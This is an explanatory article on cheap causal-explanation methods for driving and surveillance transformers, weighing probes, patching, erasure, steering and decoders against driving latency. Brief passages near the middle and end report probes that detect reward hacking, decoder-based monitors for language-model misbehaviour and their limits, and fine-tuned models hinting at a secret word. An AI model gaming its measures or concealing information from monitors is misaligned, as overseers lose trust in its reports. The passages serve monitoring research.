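# Low-cost causal explanations of large transformers in driving and surveillance

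## What a causal explanation is and how much time there is to compute one

A causal explanation of a neural network identifies which parts of its input or internal state would change its output if altered. For a network that plans a car's path, it might identify the van ahead as the reason for slowing down and rule out the trees beside the road. For a network that monitors a railway platform, it might identify the movement that triggered an alert.

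The direct way to get a causal explanation is to change one thing, run the network again and compare the two outputs. This works on any network, but a modern one has thousands of parts to change, every change needs a new run, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that need less computation: small classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input, partial re-runs, estimates from gradients, and small networks trained to imitate the output of a slow explanation method. All of these can be post-hoc, meaning they explain an already trained model without redesigning it. The model stays frozen, which means its parameters do not change during the analysis.

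### Transformers

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, a design that began in language processing. *Transformer-Based Autonomous Driving Models and Deployment-Oriented Compression*, by Zhong, Shi and colleagues, describes its spread through perception, prediction and planning for cars. A transformer for images first cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information between tokens, giving more weight to the tokens most relevant to the one being updated, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Attention usually runs as several parallel heads, each with its own weights. A component can be anything from a single neuron to a whole module, and the numbers that a layer or component computes for one input are called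 its activations.

Driving transformers often add object queries, vectors that each represent one detected object, such as a pedestrian or a parked van. The planner outputs the vehicle's future path. Some newer systems are vision-language-action models, or driving VLAs, which take camera images, may write text, and output a path.

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. A backward pass starts from a single number computed from the output and works back through the layers to find how much a small change in each activation would change that number. These rates of change are called gradients.

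### Correlation and intervention

Suppose a planner learned from recorded drives in suburbs where people slowed down near mailboxes, because mailboxes stand beside driveways and cars back out of driveways. The trained planner also brakes near mailboxes, but it may be responding to either the driveway or the mailbox. If it responds to the mailbox, it will brake for one on an open road and may fail to slow for a driveway that has none. We cannot tell which it responds to from more recordings of the same kind, because braking and mailboxes occur together in both cases. We also cannot tell from a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. A probe might detect the mailbox almost perfectly in both cases, because a network can carry information that its output never depends on.

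We can settle whether the planner relies on the mailbox by removing it from the image, leaving the driveway in and running the planner again. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports measurable and occasionally severe reliance on spurious correlations in a strong planner that otherwise responds mostly to real causes.

A deliberate change of this sort, to an input or to an activation, is an intervention. To put a number on its effect one first picks a measure M of the output, for example the speed that the planner intends two seconds from now. The effect is then

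effect = M(changed) − M(original).

In an invented example, the planned speed is 6 m/s with the mailbox and 9 m/s without it, so removing the mailbox has an effect of +3 m/s. If the speed without it were only 6.1 m/s, the mailbox would hardly affect the speed. The choice of the measure M is part of the explanation, because an object can push the path half a metre to the left without changing the planned speed, and a measure of speed would not detect the shift.

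An ablation is an intervention that removes something. In an image, one can paint over an object. Inside the network, one can set an activation to zero, to its average over a dataset or to some other neutral value. Each of these methods does more than remove its target. A grey rectangle painted on a road is itself a sort of object. Similarly, a component may never output zero in normal operation, so part of the measured effect may come from later layers receiving unusual input.

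Activation patching avoids some of this. It replaces an activation with the one that the same model computes on a contrasting input, such as the same street without the mailbox. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this on an image transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. They ran the model on a recording of rain but replaced the first feed-forward module's activation with the one it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The model's raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the classification flipped. Patching the second or third feed-forward module instead also flipped it, so the information that separates the two sounds passes through these early modules.

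Redundancy complicates this method wherever it is used. Suppose two components each carry the signal to brake for a pedestrian, and either alone is enough. Ablating one changes nothing because the other still works, so ablating components one at a time will make both look irrelevant. Yet patching either component from a scene with the pedestrian into a scene without one makes the car brake. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, while this kind of patching tests whether it is sufficient, and the answers can differ. The results also depend on the inputs used. Cirillo and colleagues note that a component with a clear causal role on one set of inputs may have a negligible one on another.

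### The cost, in forward passes

The natural unit of compute is one forward pass of the model under study. Counting passes allows methods to be compared independently of hardware, and passes are easy to convert to time once someone has timed the model. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed a pool of driving models on one type of graphics card. The smaller planners took 63 to 85 milliseconds per decision. The driving VLAs, and the planners built on models that predict future video, took 0.49 to 4.1 seconds. Size accounts for some of the gap, but a model that writes text or refines its path in steps also runs many passes per decision.

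A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one for the gradients of the activations and one for the gradients of the weights. Explaining a frozen model doesn't require the weight gradients, and software that skips them can reduce the computation towards that of one forward pass, so two is a cautious estimate. The backward pass also needs the activations from the forward pass, so they must stay in memory until it finishes, whereas in ordinary running the model can discard them layer by layer.

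Exact measurement is expensive because, as Cirillo and colleagues point out, activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. With N components and K pairs of contrasting inputs the bill is

K × (N + 2) forward passes,

where the 2 covers the two unmodified runs in each pair. Take a mid-sized image transformer with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one feed-forward module. That makes 156 components and 158 passes for one pair of inputs, or about 11 seconds at 69 milliseconds a pass. Since effects vary with the input, a trustworthy result might need a hundred pairs, and these take 18 minutes. Going down to the roughly 37,000 neurons in the feed-forward modules takes over 40 minutes for a single pair. Testing components two at a time, which would catch simple redundancy, means about 12,000 combinations.

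An intervention in layer 9 leaves layers 1 to 8 unchanged, so only the rest of the model has to be re-run. A graphics card can also process many altered copies at once, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the arithmetic. An onboard computer that is already busy with driving has little room for extra copies. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all components from two forward passes and one backward pass, about four units in total, but loses some accuracy.

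### Two ways to lose fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what actually drives the model's output. A cheap method can fall short of it in two places, and published accuracy figures often cover only one. Write F for the effect that the fast method reports, R for the effect according to the reference explanation (the slower method against which someone checks the fast one), and T for the true influence on the output. Then

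F − T = (F − R) + (R − T).

Anyone with enough computing time can measure the first bracket by running both methods on the same inputs and comparing the results. The second bracket, the error of the reference itself, is much harder to measure because T is usually unknown. Researchers can know T in cases they construct, for example by planting a false cue in the training data.

The redundant pedestrian signal shows why the split matters. Ablation, used as the reference, gives each of the two components an effect of zero. A small network trained to predict ablation results may learn to output exactly zero for both. It would then agree perfectly with the reference while being wrong about why the car braked. The two errors can also cancel, but only by luck. A high agreement score therefore shows that the faster method reproduces the reference, not that the reference is correct.

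### How long a moving car can wait

Delay has a simple physical cost. If a car travels at speed v, can brake at most at a, and its commands arrive L seconds after the camera image on which they rest, its stopping distance is

d = v²/(2a) + vL.

At 50 km/h, with firm braking at 8 m/s², the first term is 12 metres. A delay of 100 milliseconds adds 1.4 metres, and a delay of 200 milliseconds adds 2.8 metres.

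The formula comes from Weng and Yun's *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* (2026). They also tested how delay affects a complete driving loop, using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and a network that turns images from a single camera directly into driving commands. After the network computed a new command, the simulator kept applying the old one for a fixed time before switching. They tested each configuration in 12 runs, covering two routes in each of two towns at three traffic densities.

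With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, between 91.65% and 100% of runs reached the end of the route, and between 0 and 25% had a collision. At 200 milliseconds, completion fell to between 0 and 8.35%, and collisions rose to between 83% and 100%. Weng and Yun place a "cliff" at around 150 milliseconds. They give an exact result at that delay only for the network with full-resolution images, which still completed 91.65% of its runs but had a collision in 58.35% of them. So collisions rose first, and completion fell somewhere between 150 and 200 milliseconds.

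An extra metre or so of stopping distance seems too little to explain such a drop. Late steering is a likelier cause. When a correction arrives late, the error it was meant to fix has already changed, and the car begins to weave. Consistent with this, the full-resolution network's mean lane crossings rose from 9.84 at 100 milliseconds to 66.50 at 150, though the spread between runs was enormous.

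The experiment is limited. It used a ResNet-34, a convolutional network, which is an older design than the transformer. It had only twelve runs, and both towns were simulated. Most important, at delays of 100 milliseconds and above, Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between commands, so the results cannot separate the effect of older commands from the effect of fewer commands.

In a larger test on a transformer planner, performance fell more gradually as the delay grew. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) injected delays into Bench2Drive, a benchmark of difficult traffic situations that runs in CARLA, with 660 runs at each delay. Here, too, the planner made its next decision only after the delayed command had taken effect.

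| Delay | Weng and Yun: runs completed | Weng and Yun: runs with a collision | Wang and colleagues: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 91.65–100% (all delays up to 100 ms) | 0–25% (all delays up to 100 ms) | 56.4% |
| 100 ms | as above | as above | 52.1% |
| 150 ms | 91.65% (one configuration) | 58.35% (one configuration) | – |
| 200 ms | 0–8.35% | 83–100% | – |
| 500 ms | – | – | 16.7% |
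| 1,000 ms | – | – | 0.9% |

The Bench2Drive routes are much harder even without delay, so the absolute success rates are not comparable, but we can compare how they fall as delay increases. The transformer planner kept over nine tenths of its success rate at 100 milliseconds and nearly a third at 500, far beyond the delay at which the convolutional network stopped finishing routes, so 150 milliseconds is not a universal limit.

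How much delay is safe depends largely on what the car does while it waits. Huang and colleagues imposed a 500-millisecond deadline on SimLingo, a driving VLA that takes longer than that to respond, and had the car hold its last command whenever a new one was late. It collided on 80 to 90% of routes. Collision rates stayed near normal when the camera image froze for random bursts of up to 1 or 3 seconds but the model kept replanning from the current speed and position. On a real test vehicle, limited to 4 m/s, a fast controller followed the latest planned path and corrected for the car's actual position. With this setup, a three-camera planner called LTF, which has 0.81 seconds of latency of its own, completed every trip with a further 0.5 or 1.0 second of delay. With 2.0 seconds added, both trips ended with the safety driver taking over. An explanation that holds up the command is therefore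 dangerous within a few hundred milliseconds, while one that only describes a slightly old image may not affect the driving.

Many standard tests cannot detect any of this. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) points out that evaluation on recorded drives does not penalize slow inference. Closed-loop simulation, where the planner's commands move the car, often doesn't either. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) explains that Bench2Drive runs in step with the model, so its scores do not reflect inference latency. The 0-millisecond row in the table shows the result under that standard protocol for a planner that needs 110 milliseconds per decision. Adding an explanation method that doubled the latency would not change the score.

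### Slow frames, memory and energy

Latency is the time from an input's arrival to the result. Average latency is a poor guide to safety because the slowest few per cent of cases, called the tail, matter more. At ten decisions a second, one of the slowest 5% occurs every two seconds on average.

*ROSE-Drive* (2026) shows that median and mean latency can move in opposite directions. The system calls the driving model only periodically, skipping it on about 71% of time steps. For one driving model, this cut the median latency from 171.3 to 107.2 milliseconds but raised the mean from 138.9 to 155.2 milliseconds, because the periodic calls were slow. Similarly, running an explanation inside the loop on every twentieth frame would leave the median unchanged and add all of the extra time to the slowest 5% of frames.

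Huang and colleagues therefore judge latency at the 95th percentile and measure it from the camera frame to the finished plan. On their vehicle, the DriveVA model needed 1.03 seconds for inference but 1.50 seconds in total at the median, because converting and passing on the images also took time. Of six models measured on board, five met a 1.2-second deadline on inference time alone, and three met it on total time.

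Memory and energy are separate limits, and a method can stay well within one but far exceed another. One model that Huang and colleagues considered needs 70 GiB, so it does not fit on a platform with 48 GB. If a model only just fits, there may be no room for the activations that a backward pass has to store, however much time is available. Energy use depends more on the total amount of computation than on the waiting time. Wang and colleagues moved part of the work to a second graphics card, which cut the wait per decision by a factor of 4.7, from 927.6 to 198.4 milliseconds, but the computing time summed over both cards fell only by a factor of 1.6, to 578.7 milliseconds.

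### Three places for an explanation

A car can compute an explanation inside the control loop, but the next command then has to wait for it. The wait is justified only if the controller can use the explanation to change that command, for instance by making the planner disregard an object that it wrongly reacts to.

An explanation can also be computed in parallel with the loop. Wang and colleagues do not compute explanations, but their planner shows that this works for slow computations in general. A large video model takes 941.5 milliseconds per update on one card, while the planner on the other card produces a decision about every 110 milliseconds from the newest images and the last finished update. Each slow job has to finish before the next one is due, or jobs pile up. It also needs its own hardware. On Huang and colleagues' vehicle, three of five models missed the deadline once the onboard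 computer carried its standard load, and computing an explanation on the same card would add to that load.

Parallel explanations suit people who have to respond while events are still under way. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) gives passengers and backup drivers as examples, and notes that the handover from car to driver usually takes a few seconds. An explanation that arrives after one second may still help a backup driver, but one that arrives after five probably won't. It will also describe a situation that has already passed. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), general-purpose AI models steered a real car around a parking lot. With GPT-6 Astra, the car moved a median of about 4 metres, at walking pace, between the last image the model received and the acceptance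 of its command. Delay is less of a problem for the operator of a surveillance system, because the camera stays in place while the explanation is computed. The main constraint there is the number of cameras that share one computer.

An explanation computed after the event has hardly any time limit. An accident investigator can spend an hour of computing on one second of driving, and an engineer looking for a fault can spend a night. Atakishiyev and colleagues expect engineers to want more technical detail than a passenger would, and exact activation patching can supply it. But the investigator needs the recorded camera images, the exact version of the model, and any random numbers the planner drew. Without these, nobody can repeat the forward pass, so every method that depends on re-running the model fails.

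### Why a deadline is pass or fail

An explanation method that misses its deadline is unusable however accurate it is, so speed should be a requirement rather than one quality weighed against others. In *Explainability Solution Space*, Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026) rated five explanation methods for a banking system that must score a card payment and explain the score within 200 milliseconds. They combined ratings for auditability, comprehensibility, fidelity and other qualities into one utility score. Rule extraction, which summarises the whole model as if-then rules, came first with 3.90, although it is the only one of the five that cannot run in real time. Computational efficiency makes up only 2% of the score, too little to keep an unusable method from winning. Dividing the score by cost put rule extraction last, but with a ratio, high enough quality can still outweigh any delay,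 and Mestre and colleagues conclude that their framework needs a "binary feasibility gate". They used a representative system profile and typical run times rather than a live deployment, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.

Huang and colleagues built such a gate for driving models and tested it on the road. The two models with the highest benchmark scores failed the gate, and neither completed the 143-metre test route in any of its five trips. The three models that passed completed 14 of their 15 trips. These results are good evidence for the gate, but they don't prove that lateness caused both models to fail on the road. One of the two, ReCogDrive, missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds, which Huang and colleagues consider too little to explain its failed trips. The deadline was also conservative, since LTF coped with another second of delay.

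So the harm from delay grows gradually, and engineers choose exactly where to set the deadline. The deadline is pass-or-fail because an explanation can influence a command only if it is finished when the command is due, however accurate it would have been 50 milliseconds later. A method for use inside the loop has to run in the time the planner leaves, and only methods that do so are worth comparing on fidelity. On the test vehicle, LTF left about 0.39 of the 1.2 seconds available, enough for five extra forward passes at 69 milliseconds each, in a street that may hold twenty objects, while ReCogDrive did not leave enough time for even one.

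## Small probes that read a model's hidden state

A planner that uses almost all of its available time can still run a linear probe. The probe reuses an activation the model has already computed, so it needs only one small multiplication and no extra forward pass. A probe does not provide causal evidence, which has to come from interventions that engineers can run in advance on a computer outside the car.

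### Training and running a linear probe

Suppose we want to find out what a driving model's internal state contains about the vehicle ahead: whether it is braking, turning, parked and so on, with ten possible labels. We pick one layer and take its activation h, a list of d numbers. The probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b),

where W is a table of 10 × d weights, b is a list of ten offsets, and softmax converts the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one. To predict a quantity such as the distance to the vehicle, we leave out the softmax and use the score itself.

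To train the probe, we run the frozen model once over labelled drives and store each activation with its label. We then adjust W and b to minimise the average of −log p(correct label), usually with a penalty on large weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, and it typically takes minutes because the driving model doesn't have to run again. The test data should come from separate drives, since neighbouring frames of one drive are nearly identical. With 4,096 numbers per example, a linear classifier can almost always fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 examples perfectly, even a random one, so a high training score on a training set that small is little evidence that the hidden state encodes the label.

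A probe that reads 10 labels from a 4,096-wide activation takes 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 multiply-adds. A model with 10 billion parameters uses nearly every parameter once per token, so it needs about 10 billion multiply-adds per token, roughly 244,000 times as many. Probing 300 object queries at each of 32 layers takes 393 million, about 4% of the model's total for one token. Starting the probe's calculation and copying its result off the graphics card probably take longer than the arithmetic. A probe on a middle layer can finish before the model has produced its output.

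Labels are usually the main expense. Driving datasets already record the positions and types of objects, but somebody has to add labels such as "this pedestrian is about to cross".

Developers of language models already use probes for live monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task).

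### Readable but unused

The braking planner in the mailbox example could carry a readable mailbox signal without using it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) measured the same problem in vision-language-action models, which receive camera images and a written instruction and then move a robot arm. Linear probes could easily decode the instruction from the activations. To test whether the models needed the instruction, Grant and colleagues replaced it with an empty text.

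How much the model OpenVLA-OFT relied on its instruction depended on the task. Without the instruction, its success rate fell from 98.8% to 12.0% on tasks that share one scene but have different goals. It fell only from 99.2% to 96.0% on tasks where the objects in view largely reveal the goal. A probe that reads the instruction correctly can't show whether the model's success depends on it.

### Erasing, pushing and swapping

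Engineers can test whether a model uses a probed property by erasing the property from the activation, pushing the activation towards one value of the property, or swapping the property's value between two inputs.

Take a yes-or-no property, and let w be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The simplest erasure removes everything that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h)w.

If the planner still brakes as before, it may not have needed the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) named this kind of test in *Amnesic Probing*. They applied it to the language model BERT and found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on that property.

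A single projection often leaves some information about the property in the activations. For example, a model's activations might consist of two numbers that average (2, 1) when the vehicle ahead brakes and (−2, −1) when it doesn't. If a probe puts all its weight on the first number, erasing that number leaves averages of (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a new probe can still separate. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), therefore trains a new probe on what is left, projects out its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. Each round removes at least one more dimension from the activations, along with any other information stored there.

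LEACE, by Belrose and colleagues (2023), gets there in one step. For a yes-or-no property, let δ be the difference between the two class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how the numbers vary together. The edit is

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction measures how far h lies towards one class, and the edit subtracts that fraction of δ. Both class averages then equal μ, and no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. Among linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance. Nonlinear traces of the property can survive, and later transformer layers may still detect them because those layers are nonlinear.

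Pushing, usually called steering, adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation:

h′ = h + αv.

If v represents "the vehicle ahead is braking", adding αv to the hidden state should lower the planned speed when α is positive and raise it when α is negative. A graded response in both directions is better evidence than a single change in speed, because adding almost any large enough vector will disturb a planner. A random vector of the same length is a useful control.

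Swapping takes the value from a second input. With activations h₁ and h₂ from two scenes and a direction d of length 1, the edit is

h₁′ = h₁ + d(d·(h₂ − h₁)).

This is activation patching restricted to one direction, d. Only the part of the hidden state along d changes, and it takes a value that the model computed for some scene.

These checks take little time when run offline. Testing 1,000 frames, with one unmodified run, one erasure, two pushes and one swap per frame, takes 5,000 forward passes, or under six minutes at 69 milliseconds each.

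### Edits that remove too little or too much

An incomplete erasure can make a property look unused when the planner depends on it. An edit that also damages other information can cause the opposite mistake, making an unused property look used. In traffic, brake lights go together with a shrinking gap, so an edit aimed at the brake lights may also distort the encoded distance, and the planner will then react to that distortion.

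In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured the completeness and selectivity of edits to a model's hidden state. An edit is complete if it fully transforms the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. Their overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. An edit with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.3 scores 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6.

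The experiments used language models, and every method tested lost selectivity as it gained completeness. Erasing a property was almost always less reliable than setting it to a different value. The more reliable edits also changed the models' behaviour more, which suggests that some "no effect" results in the literature come from weak edits. For a planner, swapping is therefore preferable to erasing where suitable pairs of scenes exist. If only erasure is possible, engineers should train a fresh probe on the edited activations to see how much of the property remains, and use other probes to check that distance, speed and lane position are intact.

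### Offline tests, online reading

The usual compromise is to test a direction offline by intervening on it, and then only read it in the car. The offline tests can also provide a factor for converting a reading into an effect. In an invented example, raising the score for "pedestrian about to cross" by one unit lowers the planned speed by 0.8 m/s on average. If the score in the moving car is two units above normal, the estimated effect is −1.6 m/s. The online computation is still one small multiplication. But nobody has intervened on the current frame, so the estimate assumes that the property plays the same causal role there as it did in the test frames.

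New conditions can make a probe-based explanation wrong in two ways. Snow or darkness may shift the activations so that the probe misreads them, which engineers can detect by comparing its output with new labels. The function of the feature in the model's decisions may also change, but this comparison won't reveal that because the probe remains accurate. For example, a planner might respond to a pedestrian's posture by day and to the outline of a reflective jacket at night, even though the probe can still read posture from the activations at night.

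The results for OpenVLA-OFT show how large such a change can be. Engineers who validated an instruction probe on the tasks with a shared scene would have concluded that the instruction matters enormously. On the other set, the probe would have given the same reading, but removing the instruction reduced performance by only 3 percentage points.

The remedy is to repeat the interventions on frames recorded in normal operation, and again after every software update, because new weights can change both what a direction encodes and how later layers use it. Even then, the validation covers only conditions the car has already encountered, and accidents often involve new ones.

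### Directions with more effect than the network gives them

A direction can also pass an offline test too easily. Some methods search for a direction whose edit strongly changes the output, rather than taking one from a probe. The best known, distributed alignment search, trains a direction d so that replacing the hidden state's component along d with that from a second input makes the model produce the second input's answer. A November 2026 study found that this edit often has a stronger effect than anything the network itself does at that location.

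Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared such directions with whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at the same place and requires no training. They used fourteen language models and 90 text tasks. In the last state before the output, copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. Yet the learned direction, only part of that activation, had a larger effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could exceed the effect of the whole activation. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole activation, depending on the model.

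A two-number example from the paper explains how a part can exceed the whole. Let the two inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0), and let the output rise by one for each unit of either number, so its gradient is g = (1, 1). Copying the whole state changes the output by 1. A swap along a direction d of length 1 changes it by

(g·d)(d·Δ).

Along (1, 0), the direction in which the inputs differ, the effect is also 1. But along the direction halfway between Δ and g, it is 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207. This swap moves the second number by 0.354, even though that number is the same for both inputs. A swap along the perpendicular direction moves it back and has an effect of −0.207, so the two effects still add up to 1.

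Now suppose the output depends only on the second number, so g = (0, 1). The network does not use the difference between the inputs, and copying the whole state has no effect. But the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. The search has made a readable but unused property look like a cause, which is the mistake the intervention was supposed to catch.

In six smaller models, learned directions had a significantly larger effect on the answer than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 locations throughout the network. For one movie review, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 9% of the total effect, while using the learned direction there moved it by 86%. Much of the excess occurs because the edit makes later layers attend more to the edited position. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights fixed, 58% of the summed excess disappeared.

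They trace the excess to the training objective. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, keeps falling as the effect grows, until the desired answer is nearly certain. When they trained from the same starting points to match the total effect instead, the directions before the output had effects within a median of 3.0% of it. Testing on new examples is not enough to expose the problem, because an inflated direction can work just as well on them. In one group of tasks, the excess appeared on unseen prompts in 223 of 224 cases.

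Ordinary probes are less prone to this problem because they are trained to fit labels, without using the effect of an edit. In the simplified case where all inputs differ along a single direction, a heavily penalised probe recovers that direction, and its effect equals that of the whole state to first order. Either way, the check requires one more run per pair of inputs, copying the whole activation. If the direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, engineers shouldn't attribute the excess to the planner's own behaviour. The experiments covered only language models, but the first-order argument applies to any smooth network, including a planner.

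### Robot arms steered from the inside

Research on vision-language-action (VLA) models has gone beyond reading hidden states. The studies described here all concern robot arms, but a driving VLA has a similar structure.

Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during a whole episode of one task, then used them to replace its activations throughout an episode with a different scene and instruction. The model π0.5 repeated the recorded task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rates were 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, which connect their vision-language part to the action part differently.

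In a test on a physical arm, the object was then moved 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went through the grasp and released at the recorded position, sometimes holding the wrong block and sometimes holding nothing. The activations evidently encoded a location in the workspace rather than an object such as "the red block".

A probe would have had trouble detecting this. In the training data each object sits near its usual place, so a probe trained to read the target object could score well by reading the location. Steering along the probe's direction wouldn't separate object from location either, since the direction mixes them. Only a scene with the object away from its usual place can separate them. An equivalent test for a driving VLA would record activations at one junction and write them into the model's run at another with a different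 layout. The result may well differ, because a robot arm works in a fixed space while a car's surroundings keep changing.

Grant and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Training them requires no labels, and people interpret the items, called features, afterwards. These autoencoders had four or eight times as many features as the activation has numbers, with 64 active at once. For a 4,096-wide activation, finding the active features in the smaller version takes about 67 million multiply-adds, which is 1,600 times as many as the ten-label probe needs but under 1% of what a 10-billion-parameter model uses to process a token.

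Their results show that an explanation can describe an activation almost completely and still miss the part that controls the movement. When they averaged π0.5's features over its 50 action tokens and wrote the reconstruction back into the model, it accounted for over 95% of the variation in the activations, but the arm's success rate dropped from 89.9% to 3.3%. The lost few per cent evidently held the information the arm needed to get from approaching an object to gripping it.

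Using single neurons takes even less compute, since there is no dictionary to train. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined the feed-forward neurons of OpenVLA and π0. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's state. They compared this vector with the model's vocabulary to see which words it promotes. They then grouped neurons associated with "fast" or "slow" and set their activations to a constant while the model ran.

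In simulation, setting the "fast" group moved OpenVLA's arm 27.73% further on average than setting the "slow" group. This compares two interventions, so it doesn't show how much either group changed normal behaviour. With groups for "up", interventions in late layers moved the arm almost as far as interventions in all layers (0.086 against 0.098), while those in early layers hardly moved it (0.007). This is a reason to try late layers first when placing a probe, although its reading would then come later.

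Of the six related intervention studies that Grant and colleagues list, including Häon and colleagues' work, five used real robot arms and one used a simulation. Work by Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026) is the closest to a probe in the control loop. They combined linear readings of π0.5's state with small corrections and changed which object it grasped. This is promising for a planner, since the reading and the correction both take little computation. But a correction that changes a car's path could do far more harm than one that makes an arm lift higher, and it would need its own validation.

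### Decoders that turn activations into text

A probe can output only the labels its designer chose, whereas an activation-to-text decoder describes an activation in free text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a decoder from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy receives an activation and writes a text. The second, cut off after the layer the activation came from, tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The first copy is trained to write texts that allow a close reconstruction. The trained systems recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

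Training and running this method take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, one of the open models, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took 1.5 days on 16 high-end graphics cards. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, so for a 10-billion-parameter model, describing a single activation takes roughly 5 trillion multiply-adds, about 120 million times as many as the ten-label probe. At 50 tokens a second, generating the description would take ten seconds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to decode every token of transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. The method also starts from copies of the target model, so it suits a driving VLA that can write text but not a planner that outputs only a path.

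The descriptions can also be wrong. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the decoder attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Invented quotations are easy to check, but false accounts of the model's reasoning are not, so Anthropic reads the descriptions for recurring themes and looks for independent confirmation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also reports incomplete and inaccurate descriptions, and proposes a further training stage to reduce them.

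Because a decoder is itself a capable language model, it may guess the surrounding text and then describe what a model would plausibly make of it. A linear probe hardly has this problem. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this text inversion as "the usual objection" to such methods. In experiments in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanations drew on the decoder's own processing rather than the monitored model's, and such explanations can be fluent and sensible but unrelated to the actual cause.

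Some causal evidence supports them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the decoder's text mentioned a rabbit before the word appeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the text to describe a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model's activations along the difference. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

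Decoders can also keep working after some changes to the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* applied them unchanged to twelve fine-tuned models that had learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. The word appeared in the decoders' descriptions at 14 to 27% of positions. That is enough to help an auditor who can read hundreds of positions, but far too sparse for a warning that must arrive on a particular frame.

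Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a low-compute readout called the J++ lens, which averages gradients over many inputs in advance to build one linear map per layer. Applying the map to an activation reveals concepts that the model represents partway through its computation. Applying a 4,096-by-4,096 map takes about 17 million multiply-adds, not counting the step that turns the result into words.

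In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic was finding it tractable to translate activations into text, and that such tools were now the basis for its production monitors but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Those monitors check language models for misbehaviour and operate alongside other safeguards. In driving, the decoder is therefore best suited to investigating incidents afterwards, when it can suggest a cause that nobody had thought to build a probe for and investigators have time to test the suggestion by intervening on the recorded frame.

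## Removing one object at a time from a frozen driving planner

To find out which of fifty detected objects made a planner brake, an investigator can delete the objects one at a time at the model's object queries. Each deletion requires rerunning only the part of the model after the queries, so the investigator doesn't have to run the whole model fifty more times.

### Running the image backbone once

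A driving transformer with object queries usually spends most of its time producing them. Let b be the time for this part, which includes the image backbone (the network that extracts features from the camera images) and the detector. Let h be the time for the planning head, which turns the queries into a path. Testing N objects with complete runs takes

(N + 1)(b + h),

where the 1 is for the unmodified run. The alternative is to store the queries from the unmodified run, delete one at a time and re-run only the planning head. This takes

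b + (N + 1)h.

In an invented example with b = 80 ms, h = 5 ms and N = 50, complete runs take 51 × 85 = 4,335 ms, while the cached version takes 80 + 51 × 5 = 335 ms. Both give the same answer. As N grows, the speed-up approaches (b + h)/h, which is 17 here.

Some planners that refine a path in several steps also reuse the encoder's output within a single decision. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that with three refinement steps, running the encoder once instead of four times cut latency from 119 to 37 ms. Each encoder run takes 27.5 ms, so the three skipped runs account for the whole saving.

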